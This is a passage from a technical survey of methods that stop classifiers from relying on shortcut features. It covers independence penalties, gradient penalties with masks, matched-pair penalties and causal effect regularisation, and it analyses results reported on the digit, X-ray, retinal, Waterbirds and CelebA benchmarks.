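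A classifier that ranked patients by sex alone would have an AUROC of 5 on the inverted X-rays, so the unpenalised network's score of 46 reflects both disease and sex. The adversary raised this to 64, but adding an adversary to rebalanced data lowered the result from 84 to 72. The optimiser may partly explain the adversary's poor results, though no run in the benchmark tests this. The benchmark's networks trained with Adam or a close variant at a learning rate of 0.001, and Acuna and colleagues had found Adam the least stable choice for adversarial training.

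AUROC measures only how well the last layer ranks patients. To find out what each part encodes, Müller and Berens used a nearest-neighbour test, which predicts an image's label or shortcut by a vote among the 30 images closest to it in φ_Y or φ_V. The table shows how accurately the vote recovered the shortcut from φ_Y on balanced data, where 50% is ideal. The adversary has no split, so its test used all of φ. The last column shows how long training on the X-rays took to converge.

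| Method | Digits | X-rays | Retinal scans | Minutes (X-rays) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 80% | 85% | 84% | 6 |
| Rebalancing alone | 84% | 67% | 80% | 2 |
| Adversary | 59% | 69% | 76% | 19 |
| Adversary, rebalanced | 55% | 61% | 65% | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 64% | 76% | 77% | 14 |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 52% | 54% | 55% | 3 |
| MINE | 48% | 52% | 53% | 52 |
| MINE, rebalanced | 52% | 50% | 54% | 23 |
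| MMD between the parts | 72% | 82% | 88% | 5 |
| MMD between the parts, rebalanced | 98% | 60% | 96% | 1 |

Distance correlation with rebalancing separated the parts almost as well as MINE and took 3 minutes instead of 52. However, the φ_Y it produced often collapsed to a line, so one of the two dimensions added almost no information. A two-class task needs only one dimension, but a designer who wants to reuse φ_Y for a finer diagnosis would lose information.

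Distance correlation gained far more from rebalancing than MINE did, partly because it only weakly discourages the shortcut on the original data. Suppose φ_Y encodes only the disease and φ_V only the patient's sex. Disease and sex agree in 95% of the training data, so the distance correlation between φ_Y and φ_V is 0.90. If φ_Y encoded sex instead, it would be 1. The penalty therefore falls by only a tenth when the network stops using the shortcut, and the network can lower it further only by giving up information about disease or sex. On rebalanced data, the same change lowers the penalty from 1 to 0.

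This argument applies to MINE too, but less strongly. The mutual information is 0.69 if both parts record sex and 0.49 for the perfect split, so the perfect split lowers the penalty by more than a quarter. That may help to explain why MINE did well without rebalancing, though this is inferred from an idealised case. MINE also trained for 132 passes through the X-rays, compared with 19 for distance correlation, and its estimator was updated many more times than that. The benchmark therefore can't separate the effect of the measure from that of the longer training.

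MINE's success also seems to conflict with the results of Funke and colleagues, whose networks did badly when they minimised unconditional mutual information on correlated data. In their CelebA experiment, such a network seemed to do well on the inverted test set but did poorly on data with the training correlation. Müller and Berens had no test set with the training correlation, so they could have missed a similar drop in performance. But a network that used the shortcut in reverse should score higher on inverted data than on balanced data, and MINE showed no clear sign of this. It scored 98 on inverted and 96 on balanced digits, a difference within the spread between runs, and 85 on inverted and 88 on balanced X-rays.

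How much these methods help depends on how strongly the label and the shortcut are correlated. When Müller and Berens varied the correlation, no method gained much on the digits until the agreement between label and shortcut exceeded 85%, and on the retinal scans improvements began at about 90%. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. Above 90%, where help is most needed, the adversary without rebalancing got worse on the X-rays.

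### Two equal coins

The MMD penalty in the benchmark separated the parts poorly. With rebalancing, it left more of the shortcut in φ_Y than training without any penalty did on the digits and retinal scans. Müller and Berens suggest that kernel measures may be sensitive to how the features are distributed. A more basic explanation is that, as noted earlier, this MMD compares the distributions of φ_Y and φ_V and so does not measure their dependence.

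Let each part record one fair coin flip.

| The two parts | MMD between the parts | Distance correlation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same coin, recorded twice as 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Two separate coins, each recorded as 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two separate coins, one recorded as 0 or 1, the other as 5 or 6 | above 0 | 0 | 0 |

The MMD does not penalise the exact copy in the first row, because each part is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. It does penalise the parts in the last row, even though they are independent.

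Since φ_V has to encode the shortcut, the encoder can easily make the two distributions match by encoding the shortcut in φ_Y as well. The nearest-neighbour test suggests that this happened on the retinal scans. With the MMD penalty and rebalancing, the nearest-neighbour vote recovered the filter from φ_Y with 96% accuracy and the disease from φ_V with 80%, so each part contained much of the information meant for the other. The last layer could still learn from the rebalanced data to ignore the filter, which would explain the high AUROC of 93 on inverted scans.

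## Using marked regions and matched pairs

A shortcut label such as "water" describes a whole photograph. It does not show where the water is or what the same bird would look like on land. Penalties that use such labels therefore compare groups of photographs. They cannot separate bird from background if every waterbird in the training data is on water, and a classifier can satisfy them while its prediction for an individual bird still depends on the background. Marked regions and matched pairs can help with both problems because they describe the shortcut inside individual examples.

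### Penalising sensitivity to the background

A mask marks a region of a photograph by assigning 1 to each pixel that should not matter, such as those in the background, and 0 to the rest. Small changes to the pixels marked 1 should not change the network's output. The *input gradient* measures how far a network violates this requirement. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the output changes as that pixel gets brighter.

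Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned the input gradient into a penalty. For an image with pixels x_d, mask entries A_d and predicted probabilities p₁ to p_K for the K classes, the penalty is

Σ_d (A_d × slope of [log p₁ + … + log p_K] with respect to x_d)².

In a linear classifier, the slope of the score with respect to a pixel is that pixel's weight, so the penalty would be weight decay on the marked pixels alone. In a deeper network, the slope depends on the photograph, and each photograph can have its own mask that follows the bird's outline. Photographs without a mask add nothing to the penalty, so the designer can mark only part of the data. The penalty shrinks slopes in irrelevant regions but has no term to enlarge them in relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant slope should be.

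In 2017, Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in training but was random in testing. A small network without the penalty scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. With the penalty applied to the squares, its test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits. The researchers set λ to 1,000, which made the penalty and the training loss similar in size.

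Another of their experiments shows that masking a small share of the images can be enough. In small images of 25 coloured pixels, two rules identified the class equally well, one based on the corners and the other on the top row. Without masks, the network always learned the corner rule. Masking the corners made it learn the top-row rule instead. This took masks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but only 50 when every training batch included some of the masked images.

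### Steep in the middle and flat at both ends

A small gradient at a photograph does not mean that the network ignores the marked pixels. Suppose the output depends on a single shortcut input *v*, which is 0 for land and 1 for water, through a logistic function with slope 20:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(*v* − 0.5))).

As *v* goes from 0 to 1, the probability of "waterbird" rises from 0.00005 to 0.99995, so changing the shortcut alone is enough to reverse the answer. The slope of p is 20p(1 − p), which is about 0.0009 at both ends. Its square is less than a millionth, so even with λ = 1,000 the penalty adds less than 0.001 to the loss. The slope reaches 5 at *v* = 0.5, but no photographs have that value.

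The result depends on which quantity the designer differentiates.

| Quantity | Slope at *v* = 0 | Slope at *v* = 0.5 | Slope at *v* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "waterbird" | 0.0009 | 5 | 0.0009 |
| Log-probability of the predicted class | −0.0009 | −10 or 10 | 0.0009 |
| Sum of both log-probabilities | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| Score before the logistic function | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The sum of log-probabilities stays steep because it includes the class to which the network assigns almost no probability. At *v* = 1, the log-probability of "landbird" is about −10 and still falling at a rate of 20, although the probability itself is close to zero and barely changes. The sum is flat only where the network gives the classes equal probability. Ross and colleagues found that penalising log-probabilities worked best. Summing over the classes was only slightly more stable than using the predicted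 class, perhaps because the penalty acts from the start of training, before the probabilities become extreme.

Choosing a better output does not help if the steep unit is inside the network. Suppose a hidden unit *u* follows the same curve and the last layer computes the score 8*u* − 4. Changing the background then moves the score from −4 to 4 and the probability from 2% to 98%. But the slope of the score is only about 0.007 at each end, so every quantity in the table is nearly flat at every photograph.

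### Looking for the steepest point nearby

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) replaces the gradient at the photograph with the largest gradient among all versions of the photograph in which the marked pixels have changed by at most ε and the others have stayed the same. For the hidden unit above, the largest slope is about 0.05 within ε = 0.1 of either end, 2.8 within 0.3 and 40 within 0.5. The method therefore detects the switch only if ε covers much of the distance between the shortcut's values, so an ε suited to imperceptible changes would miss it.

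If the largest slope in the neighbourhood is δ, changing the marked pixels within it changes the output by at most δε. Ghitu and colleagues derive a slightly looser bound, δε(1 + ε/2), from a curvature argument which assumes that a limit on the gradient also limits how fast the gradient changes. That is not true in general. The simpler bound doesn't need this assumption, because a function cannot change by more than its largest slope times the distance moved.

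Finding the exact maximum is computationally infeasible for most networks, so the method uses one of three approximations. The first tries random changes to the marked pixels and keeps the worst. The second searches for the worst change by gradient steps. Both can miss the true maximum. The third calculates an interval, layer by layer, that must contain every possible gradient. This gives an upper bound, but it may be far too high. As printed, the formulas for all three measure how much the gradient changes within the neighbourhood. On its own, that quantity is zero for a linear dependence on the shortcut, however strong, so an implementation should penalise the size of the gradient, as the main objective does.

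The table gives worst-group accuracy. The earlier robust method limits how much the output changes when the marked inputs change, and adds the penalty of Ross and colleagues.

| Data and shortcut | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Earlier robust method | Random search | Gradient search | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, grey squares | 22.4% | 85.4% | 88.1% | 88.9% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
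| Skin images, planted squares | 48.4% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 69.5% | 70.5% | 78.1% |
| Film reviews, planted names | 0.1% | 64.7% | – | 74.0% | 83.0% | – |
| Skin images, real coloured patches | 51.7% | 63.0% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 66.7% | 71.5% |
| Plants, background | 52.5% | 64.8% | 76.0% | 66.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

The upper-bound version beats the plain gradient penalty by 8 to 18 points wherever both have a result. Its lead over the earlier robust method is 6 to 8 points on three image sets and less than one point on the skin images with real patches. On the plants, the standard deviation between runs was 21 points for the gradient penalty and 29 for random search, but about 1 for the upper bound.

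The upper bound loosens with each layer because the intervals widen, and the study has no results for it on its two large pretrained networks, one for film reviews and one for photographs. On smaller networks, its accuracy dropped quickly when the researchers changed the number of layers. A designer with a large network is left with the two searches, which offer no guarantee.

Ghitu and colleagues also found that much of the benefit credited to masks came from ordinary weight decay. On the digits, the accuracy of the older methods hardly changed with the share of images that had masks, but fell quickly when weight decay was changed from its tuned value. In the linear task of Puli and colleagues, described earlier, weight decay did not stop the classifier from relying on the shortcut, because the shortcut needed only a small weight. Telling ten digits apart by a single shade of grey requires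 sharp distinctions and probably large weights, which would explain why weight decay discourages the shortcut on the digits.

The quality of the masks mattered more than their number. The upper-bound version kept its accuracy on the digits as long as some images had masks. Masks that were too large did the most harm because they also suppressed the intended feature, while masks that were too small did little harm. An annotator who is unsure where the bird ends should therefore leave the doubtful pixels unmarked.

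### Better-looking explanations, similar behaviour

A map of the input gradient is also a common way to explain a prediction. It highlights the pixels to which the output is most sensitive, and is one kind of *attribution*, a score for how much each part of the input contributed. A penalty on attributions changes the explanation directly, but may not change how the network decides. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) designed a benchmark in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* to test whether it does.

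They pasted pictures of clothing onto small photographs and trained networks to name the item of clothing, out of ten kinds. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. It matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, and in 10%, the chance level, of the shifted test images. They used a convolutional network, ResNet18, and a vision transformer pretrained on ordinary photographs. The mask marked the clothing, and they added one of four terms to the training loss:

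- the log-loss on a second copy of the image with everything but the clothing blanked out;
- a penalty on confident predictions when the clothing is covered;
- a penalty on the share of attribution that falls outside the clothing;
- a penalty on the mismatch between the attribution map and the mask.

Training on the foreground-only copies improved accuracy the most, by up to 4.8 points on average. The two attribution penalties improved it by at most 1.6 points on average, but they raised the share of attribution inside the clothing by up to 14 points on average, more than the other methods did. Choosing a method by its attribution maps would therefore have missed the most accurate one.

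In the benchmark, Dembinsky and colleagues also tested more directly what the networks used, by showing them the clothing alone and then the shortcut alone. After foreground-only training, ResNet18 generally did better on the clothing and relied less on the shortcut, at least when the shortcut was a corner square or a strongly correlated background. The attribution penalties had smaller and less consistent effects. Covering the clothing and penalising confidence sometimes made the network worse at recognising both the clothing and the shortcut.

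Colour casts were hard for every method. Marked regions are better suited to shortcuts in a specific part of the image, such as a corner square or a background, which a mask can remove. A colour cast also tints the clothing, so blanking out the rest of the image doesn't remove the tint. The attribution penalties did somewhat better relative to foreground-only training on colour casts than on other shortcuts, but their gains were still small.

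These gains are probably overstated. According to the main text, the researchers chose λ for each method by its accuracy on the shifted test images, which were also used to measure the gain. According to an appendix, they used the validation set instead. If the main text is right, each gain is the best result from five values of λ, and a designer without shifted data should expect smaller gains. This would favour all the methods, though, so their ranking is more reliable than the size of the gains.

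The gap between maps and behaviour may be partly due to how the penalties measure attribution. They rescale each map so that its entries sum to 1, so a network can reduce the share outside the clothing by becoming more sensitive inside it. Suppose the output has a slope of 1 in a background pixel and 1 in a clothing pixel, so that half of the attribution is in the background. Adding a ripple of 0.01 × sin(900*x*) in the clothing pixel adds up to 9 to the slope there, which can cut the background's share to about a tenth. The ripple never changes the output by more than 0.01, and the background has as much influence as before. The benchmark does not show whether the networks did anything like this. The penalty of Ross and colleagues does not rescale the gradient, so the results do not test it directly.

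In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) tested this gradient penalty on small training sets, where it rarely beat training on labels alone. In one experiment, 30 networks learned to tell upward from downward triangles using 100 examples, and then classified pentagons cut from the middle of such triangles. Average accuracy was 67.3% with labels alone, 60.5% with the gradient penalty and 85.5% with Tao and Shokri's own method. They suggest that the gradients of the loss and the penalty can point in opposite directions and partly cancel. Their method instead alternates between training the network on the labels and training an extra layer to make the features of the full image resemble those of the image with only the marked region visible.

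The successful methods in both studies thus feed masked images to the network. This does not fully prevent shortcut learning, because a network can still do well on both the full and the masked training photographs by using the background whenever there is one and the bird only when the background is blank. Preventing this requires training images that show the same bird on two backgrounds.

### Penalising differences within a group

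Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, collect examples into groups that share a label and an identity, such as several photographs of one person wearing glasses. Anything that varies within a group is irrelevant to the label, so the output should not vary either. Their penalty is the variance of the output within each group, averaged over the groups. For a pair of inputs x and x′, the variance is

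(f(x) − f(x′))² / 4.

The designer does not have to name the shortcut or record its value. The penalty also compares the two ends of the shortcut's range directly, so a steep switch between them increases it. In the logistic example, the two scores are −10 and 10, and their variance is 100.

Using matched pairs comes closer to counterfactual invariance than the independence constraints do, because each pair supplies a second version of an example, which an ordinary data set lacks. If the pairs are accurate, the designer can choose a constraint without knowing whether the shortcut is causal, confounded or selected.

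In the earlier linear classifier, *a* is the weight on the bird coordinate and *b* is the weight on the background coordinate, which is +10 or −10. The scores of the two versions in a pair differ by 20*b*, so the penalty is 100*b*². It shrinks *b* without penalising *a*, even if bird and background always agree in the training data. One pair is enough because the shortcut has only one direction. If the shortcut has *q* directions, a strong penalty removes all of them only if the differences within the groups span all *q* directions.

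Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen proved a result of this kind for logistic regression, with a shortcut that affects the image linearly. If the shortcut can change by any amount, the loss of the unpenalised classifier grows without limit. With an infinitely strong penalty, the classifier's worst-case loss approaches the lowest achievable as the amount of data grows. They also showed that, for small changes, the penalty's strength corresponds to the size of the change it protects against.

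They tested the penalty in 2017 on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. In one task, the network had to recognise sex, and glasses were the shortcut because most men in the training data wore them and most women did not. In the other, it had to recognise glasses, and the shortcut was image quality, which the researchers had lowered in pictures of people with glasses. Each cell gives the error rate without the penalty, then with it.

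| Task and groups | Training correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 500 grouped images, half of men | 2.0%, 5.9% | 38.5%, 24.1% |
| Sex, 500 grouped images, all of men | 1.9%, 10.1% | 49.4%, 35.7% |
| Sex, 500 grouped images, pretrained features | 5.5%, 5.9% | 30.3%, 21.7% |
| Glasses, 5,000 grouped images | 2%, 13% | 65%, 28% |

In the first three rows, the grouped images make up only 3% of the 16,982 training images, and using them reduces the error on reversed data by more than a quarter. In the last row, they make up a quarter of the data, and the penalty cuts the error on reversed data by more than half, but only to 28%. It also raises the error on data like the training data from 2% to 13%. Some of that rise is unavoidable, because image quality no longer helps.

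When the researchers grouped images by label alone, without using identities, the penalty did not reduce the error on reversed data. Such groups contain different people, so the penalty discourages all variation within a class.

Two photographs of one person also differ in pose, lighting and expression, which makes the effect of image quality harder to isolate. In a variation on the last experiment, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen paired each of 5,000 images with a copy of itself at a slightly different compression level, and the penalty worked better. Adding the same copies as ordinary training images, without the penalty, made no noticeable difference, because the copies of people with glasses were still of low quality, so the correlation between glasses and quality remained. But groups of real photographs have an advantage when the designer doesn't know what the shortcut is, because they can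 reveal any feature that varies between photographs of the same person, though not one that stays constant, such as the studio if an actor's pictures were all taken in the same one.

### A hundred edited pairs

A network can minimise a strong variance penalty by giving every input the same output. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) addresses this problem and avoids a fixed λ. Each pair consists of an original image and a copy edited to change the shortcut, for example by recolouring a digit.

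The method compares the two versions of an image by their contributions to each class score. A contribution is one coordinate of the feature vector φ multiplied by its weight in the last layer. This is stricter than comparing the scores, because if one contribution rises by 1 and another falls by 1, the score stays the same but the contributions differ. The objective for the pairs adds two terms. The first is the distance between the contributions of the two versions. The second grows if images with different labels have contributions closer than a set margin, which prevents a constant output from minimising the objective.

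Each training step has two parts:

1. Update the weights to lower the objective for the pairs.
2. Update the weights to lower the ordinary training loss, with a limit on the size of the update.

The limit depends on how often the network gives the two versions of a pair different labels. If this share reaches a threshold, such as 10%, the researchers scale the training-loss gradient to a fraction of the length of the gradient from the first part. Otherwise, the training-loss gradient may be up to twice as long as the gradient from the first part. The penalty is therefore strong while the network still uses the shortcut and weaker afterwards. The designer still has to choose the threshold and the fraction, which replace λ.

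The researchers tested the method on three data sets, with 40 to 1,208 pairs. In coloured MNIST, the link between colour and label is reversed in testing. In Waterbirds-100, all the training photographs show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land. In CelebA, the label is blond hair and the shortcut is gender. The figures are test accuracy for coloured MNIST and worst-group accuracy for the other two.

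| Pairs | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 37.9% | 47.8% |
| 40 | 67.6% | 83.9% | 67.5% |
| 124 | 71.2% | 86.3% | 66.8% |
| 388 | 72.1% | 86.9% | 73.2% |
| 1,208 | 72.8% | 87.0% | 74.7% |

Most of the gain comes from the first 40 pairs, which are less than 1% of each training set. With 1,208 pairs, the difference between accuracy on the digits and the 73.1% that a network reaches on digits without colour is within the variation between runs. But Surner and colleagues tuned the settings for the digits on part of the original test set, where the correlation is already reversed, so their accuracy on the digits is optimistic, as earlier results on coloured MNIST are for the same reason.

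Waterbirds-100 is the more important test, because no reweighting or independence penalty can separate two features that always occur together. It also allows a rough comparison with marked regions. Training with 124 matched pairs reached 86.3%. In earlier work, attribution penalties that used a box around the bird reached 41.0% to 56.1%, and a method that matched the network's attention to a text description reached 56.7%. When the task was to recognise the background instead, with the bird as the shortcut, the pairs raised worst-group accuracy from 62.7% to 86.7%.

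The pairs contain more information than the boxes, though. They include waterbirds on land, which the training set lacks, and the second term of the objective uses the pairs' labels. The comparison does not include a network that simply received the edited photographs as extra training examples, so it cannot separate the benefit of the training procedure from that of the new images. The extra passes took about three times as much computation as ordinary training, but smaller batches of pairs reduced this to about one and a half times with similar accuracy.

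### When the edit changes the bird

Every penalty on pairs assumes that the two versions agree in the intended feature. Suppose the cut-out loses detail at the edges, so pasting a bird onto a new background halves its bird coordinate. A waterbird in its original photograph scores *a* + 10*b*, and the version on land scores 0.5*a* − 10*b*. The difference is 0.5*a* + 20*b*, and a strong penalty drives it to zero by setting *b* = −0.025*a*. This reverses the background's effect, so an undamaged waterbird scores 0.75*a* on water and 1.25*a* on land. Landbirds moved onto water lead to the same equation, so adding them does not correct the error.

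The problem is worse if different edits damage the bird by different amounts. If another edit reduces the bird coordinate by only a fifth, its difference is 0.2*a* + 20*b*. Both differences can be zero only if *a* = *b* = 0, so a strict penalty forces the classifier to ignore the bird as well as the background.

The problem occurs with real images, such as the portraits in CelebA. Surner and colleagues used an image generator to change each person's gender while keeping the hair colour. Gender and hairstyle are linked in such portraits, so a realistic edit often has to change both. The generator also left its own traces in the images. With the edited images, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.7%, but its standard deviation between runs was 8 points, and overall accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.8%. Group DRO, which uses a gender label for every training image, reached 88.9% on the worst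 group, and a two-stage method that trains without gender labels reached 81.1%.

The best disagreement threshold was 10% on the digits and birds, where the edits are clean, but around 50% on CelebA, where stricter thresholds prevented the network from learning about hair. A designer with unreliable pairs will therefore probably have to enforce agreement less strictly, which leaves more of the shortcut in place.

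Putting both versions of a pair through the same edit avoids some damage. In the bird example, the designer can paste the cut-out onto a new lake and onto a new field, instead of comparing the original photograph with one pasted version. Both birds then have the same frayed edges and the same bird coordinate of 0.5, which cancels, so the difference is 20*b* again. This doesn't help with a generated portrait if the change of gender itself alters the hair. Someone has to inspect such pairs one by one, which is feasible for 124 portraits but much harder for a whole training set.

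## When the shortcut is not labelled or not known

Shortcut labels, masks and edited pairs all require someone to have identified the shortcut, and often nobody has. A hospital may know a few signs that a model should use, or have dozens of recorded facts about each patient without knowing which affect the scan, or have only scans and diagnoses. Methods exist for each situation, and each relies on an assumption in place of the missing knowledge.

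### Some intended features are known

Suppose the last layer of a bird classifier receives a list of features for each photograph. An expert recognises two of them, webbed feet and bill shape, as intended. The others come from a network trained on different images, and nobody has worked out what they represent. Some describe the bird and some the background.

A *selective* penalty applies only to the weights on the unrecognised features. Selective L1 is the sum of the absolute weights, and selective L2 is the sum of the squared weights. Both remove a shortcut that merely repeats what the known features show, because the classifier can move the shortcut's weight onto the known features, which are not penalised, and fit the training data equally well.

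Wang, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Credible Models*, proposed a penalty called expert yielded estimates (EYE), which combines the two forms:

A + √(A² + K²),

where A is the sum of the absolute weights on unrecognised features and K² is the sum of the squared weights on known ones. Suppose a known feature and an unrecognised one agree in every training example, so that only the sum of their weights matters, and fitting the data requires a sum of 1. The penalty is 1 if the known feature has all the weight, 1.21 if the two share it equally, and 2 if the unrecognised feature has it all. The best solution therefore gives the unrecognised feature a weight of exactly zero. Wang and colleagues prove this property for least-squares regression.

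With a simpler mixture, such as A + K²/2, where A is the size of the weight on the unrecognised feature and K the size of the weight on the known one, the choice between the features depends on the scale of the weights. If the weights have to sum to 3, putting everything on the known feature gives a penalty of 4.5, while putting 1 on it and 2 on the unrecognised feature gives 2.5. The EYE penalty grows in proportion to the weights, so their scale doesn't affect the choice.

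The penalty was meant for medical risk models that doctors would be willing to use. On two tasks with patient data, the models still predicted well, and the features with the largest weights matched established risk factors at least twice as well as under the next best penalty, measured by average precision. This shows that the models agree with experts, but not how they perform once a correlation changes.

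### An unrecognised intended feature that agrees with the shortcut

The difficult case is when no known feature carries the same information as the shortcut, but an unrecognised intended feature does. Let *a* be the weight on that intended feature and *b* the weight on the shortcut. If the two features agree in every training example and fitting the data requires *a* + *b* = 1, then every such split gives the same training loss, and the penalty determines the values of *a* and *b*.

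L2 is smallest when both weights are 0.5, so the shortcut keeps half the influence. L1 equals 1 for every split without negative weights, so which split results depends on chance, such as the random starting point of training. EYE reduces to a multiple of L1 here because neither feature is known.

*Causal effect regularisation* adds the missing information. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, first estimate how much a change in each feature would change the label, then penalise each feature in inverse proportion to the size of that effect. If the estimated effects are 1 for the intended feature and 0.001 for the shortcut, the penalty on squared weights is

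*a*² + 1,000*b*²,

which is smallest when *b* = 1/1,001, or about 0.001. In general, the shortcut's share of the weight equals its share of the two estimated effects. If the estimates are wrong and both features receive the same effect, the shortcut is back at one half.

Kumar and colleagues claim more robustness than this. They prove that only the ranking of the estimated effects has to be correct for a linear classifier whose coordinates separate the features. The difference arises because their linear version penalises the size of each feature's weight rather than its square, which puts all the weight on the feature with the larger estimated effect.

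| Estimated effects (intended, shortcut) | Shortcut's weight, squared penalty | Shortcut's weight, unsquared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.56 | 1 |

The unsquared penalty works even with poor estimates as long as their order is right, but a small error that reverses the order makes the model rely entirely on the shortcut.

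For a neural network, the penalty compares predictions instead of weights. The designer takes an input x, changes one attribute to obtain x′, and penalises

[(f(x) − f(x′)) − estimated effect]².

When the estimated effect is zero, this is the variance penalty on matched pairs, up to a constant factor. When the effect is larger, the classifier has to respond to the attribute by the estimated amount. The designer therefore doesn't have to declare in advance which attributes are shortcuts, but still needs edited inputs.

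The method's weak point is its estimate of each attribute's effect on the label. Kumar and colleagues show that the data determine these effects in two situations. In the first, the label depends only on the input, as when annotators name the bird in a photograph, and the designer can produce edited inputs. The effect of the background is then the average change in the label's probability when the background changes. In the second, every attribute that influences the label is recorded, and ordinary data are enough. When an unrecorded attribute also influences the label, the effects may be impossible to recover.

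Even in the favourable situation, estimating the effect of the background requires the label's probability for edited photographs, such as a waterbird pasted onto a field. If that probability comes from a classifier that has learned the shortcut, it will classify the bird as a landbird, and the estimated effect of the background will be large. Having people label the edited photographs avoids this problem. Kumar and colleagues estimated the effects from data in their own 2023 tests, which included tweets with the author's race as the shortcut. They reported that their classifiers relied on the shortcut much less than those trained with earlier methods, especially when it was highly correlated with the label, and were similarly or more accurate.

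### Where the penalties succeed and fail

Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, compared the four penalties on artificial data where the right answer is known. The label depends on two known features, K₁ and K₂, and two unrecognised ones, R₁ and R₂, all independent of each other:

Y = 4K₁ − 0.5K₂ + R₁ + 2R₂.

They added a shortcut in one of three ways and trained a linear model on standardised inputs. The shortcut was random in the test data.

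| How the shortcut was made | L1, L2 and EYE | Causal effect penalty |
|---|---|---|
| From known features: 1.5K₁ − 0.5K₂ | succeed | succeeds |
| From unrecognised features and K₂: −0.5K₂ + R₁ + 2R₂ | fail | succeeds |
| From the label, plus noise | fail | succeeds |

The second row follows from how the penalties are calculated. The label equals 4K₁ plus the shortcut, so the shortcut can replace both unrecognised features. After standardisation, this takes a weight of about 2.3 on the shortcut, compared with weights of 1 and 2 on the two features, which add up to 3. The L1 penalty is therefore lowest when the shortcut fully replaces the two features. The L2 penalty is lowest when the shortcut supplies about half of their combined contribution to the prediction. Making the penalty on the shortcut a thousand times stronger reduces its share of that contribution to about a thousandth.

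That last result depends on information the other methods did not have, namely which feature was the shortcut. To study the penalty separately from the quality of the estimates, Hong and colleagues did not estimate the effects but set them by hand, the shortcut's to 0.001 and every other to 1. The experiment shows that the penalty works once somebody has identified the shortcut. It does not show whether an estimator could have identified it, particularly in the third row, where the shortcut has a correlation of about 0.98 with the label.

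A further experiment used a shortcut built from one known and one unrecognised feature, and varied how strongly the shortcut correlated with the unrecognised feature. The table shows the mean squared error on test data. Training error was practically zero throughout.

| Correlation with the unrecognised feature | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EYE | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
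| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.57 | 0.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.32 | 4.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 5.89 | 0.00 |

L2 and EYE did worse than no penalty once the correlation reached 0.15, and at 0.41 the error with EYE was about 25 times as large as without it. EYE also penalises weight on known features, so relying on a shortcut that summarises known and unrecognised features lowers the penalty for both. L1 did better than no penalty in every row but the last, where the error was the same.

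These numbers conflict with a proposition in the same paper, which states that L2 never increases the weight on a shortcut. The proof shows that L2 shrinks the solution along certain directions in the data, each a mix of several features, but the weight on a single feature can still grow when this happens. Hong and colleagues also advise standardising all features because, they say, the shortcut's coefficients on the known and the unrecognised feature then sum to 1, which would make L1 and EYE succeed. For independent features, the squares of these coefficients sum to 1 instead, as with 0.6 and 0.8. The inputs in the three-way comparison were standardised, and both penalties still failed in two of the three cases.

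Hong and colleagues trained a multi-layer network with ten units in its first layer and applied the penalties to that layer's weights. The penalties failed to remove the shortcut even in the easier case, where it depended only on known features, although they had done so in the linear model. The researchers suggest that depth weakens the penalty. One likely mechanism is that later layers can amplify a small signal, so a small first-layer weight on the shortcut adds little to the penalty but can still have a large effect on the output. The researchers recommend simple models for this kind of regularisation. A designer can follow that advice with a large network by freezing all but a linear last layer and penalising only that layer's weights.

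They also ran three tests on real data. In the first two, they trained a linear layer on features that other networks had extracted from the images or sentences. In the third, they trained a regression model directly on recorded patient variables.

- In coloured MNIST, the colour matched the label in every training image and the opposite label in testing. With a suitable penalty strength, the classifier ranked test images well.
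- In MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task (called MNLI above), every contradiction in training contained a negation word, and in testing the negation words appeared in the other class. Penalties strong enough to reduce the shortcut also reduced predictive performance.
- In intensive-care records from the MIMIC-IV database, the task was to predict the length of a patient's stay. The researchers generated ten shortcut variables from the length of stay itself, and the penalties had difficulty suppressing them.

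The success on the digits depends heavily on the known features, which came from a network that the researchers had trained on digits with random colours. A designer who has such images can use that network as the classifier. In the intensive-care test, the researchers counted a variable as "known" if its correlation with the length of stay was above 0.1, as it was for 12 of the 19 variables. This criterion is statistical and uses no medical knowledge, so the test provides little evidence of what an expert's list of causes could achieve.

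### Choosing shortcuts from a long list

Many data sets come with more labels than the task needs. The record for a retinal scan may include the camera model, the patient's age and sex, and a medical history. Enforcing independence from all of these is possible in principle, but the rebalancing weights become unstable. Two binary shortcut labels and a binary task label give 8 combinations to balance, while twelve binary shortcut labels give 8,192, most of which will be empty in any ordinary data set.

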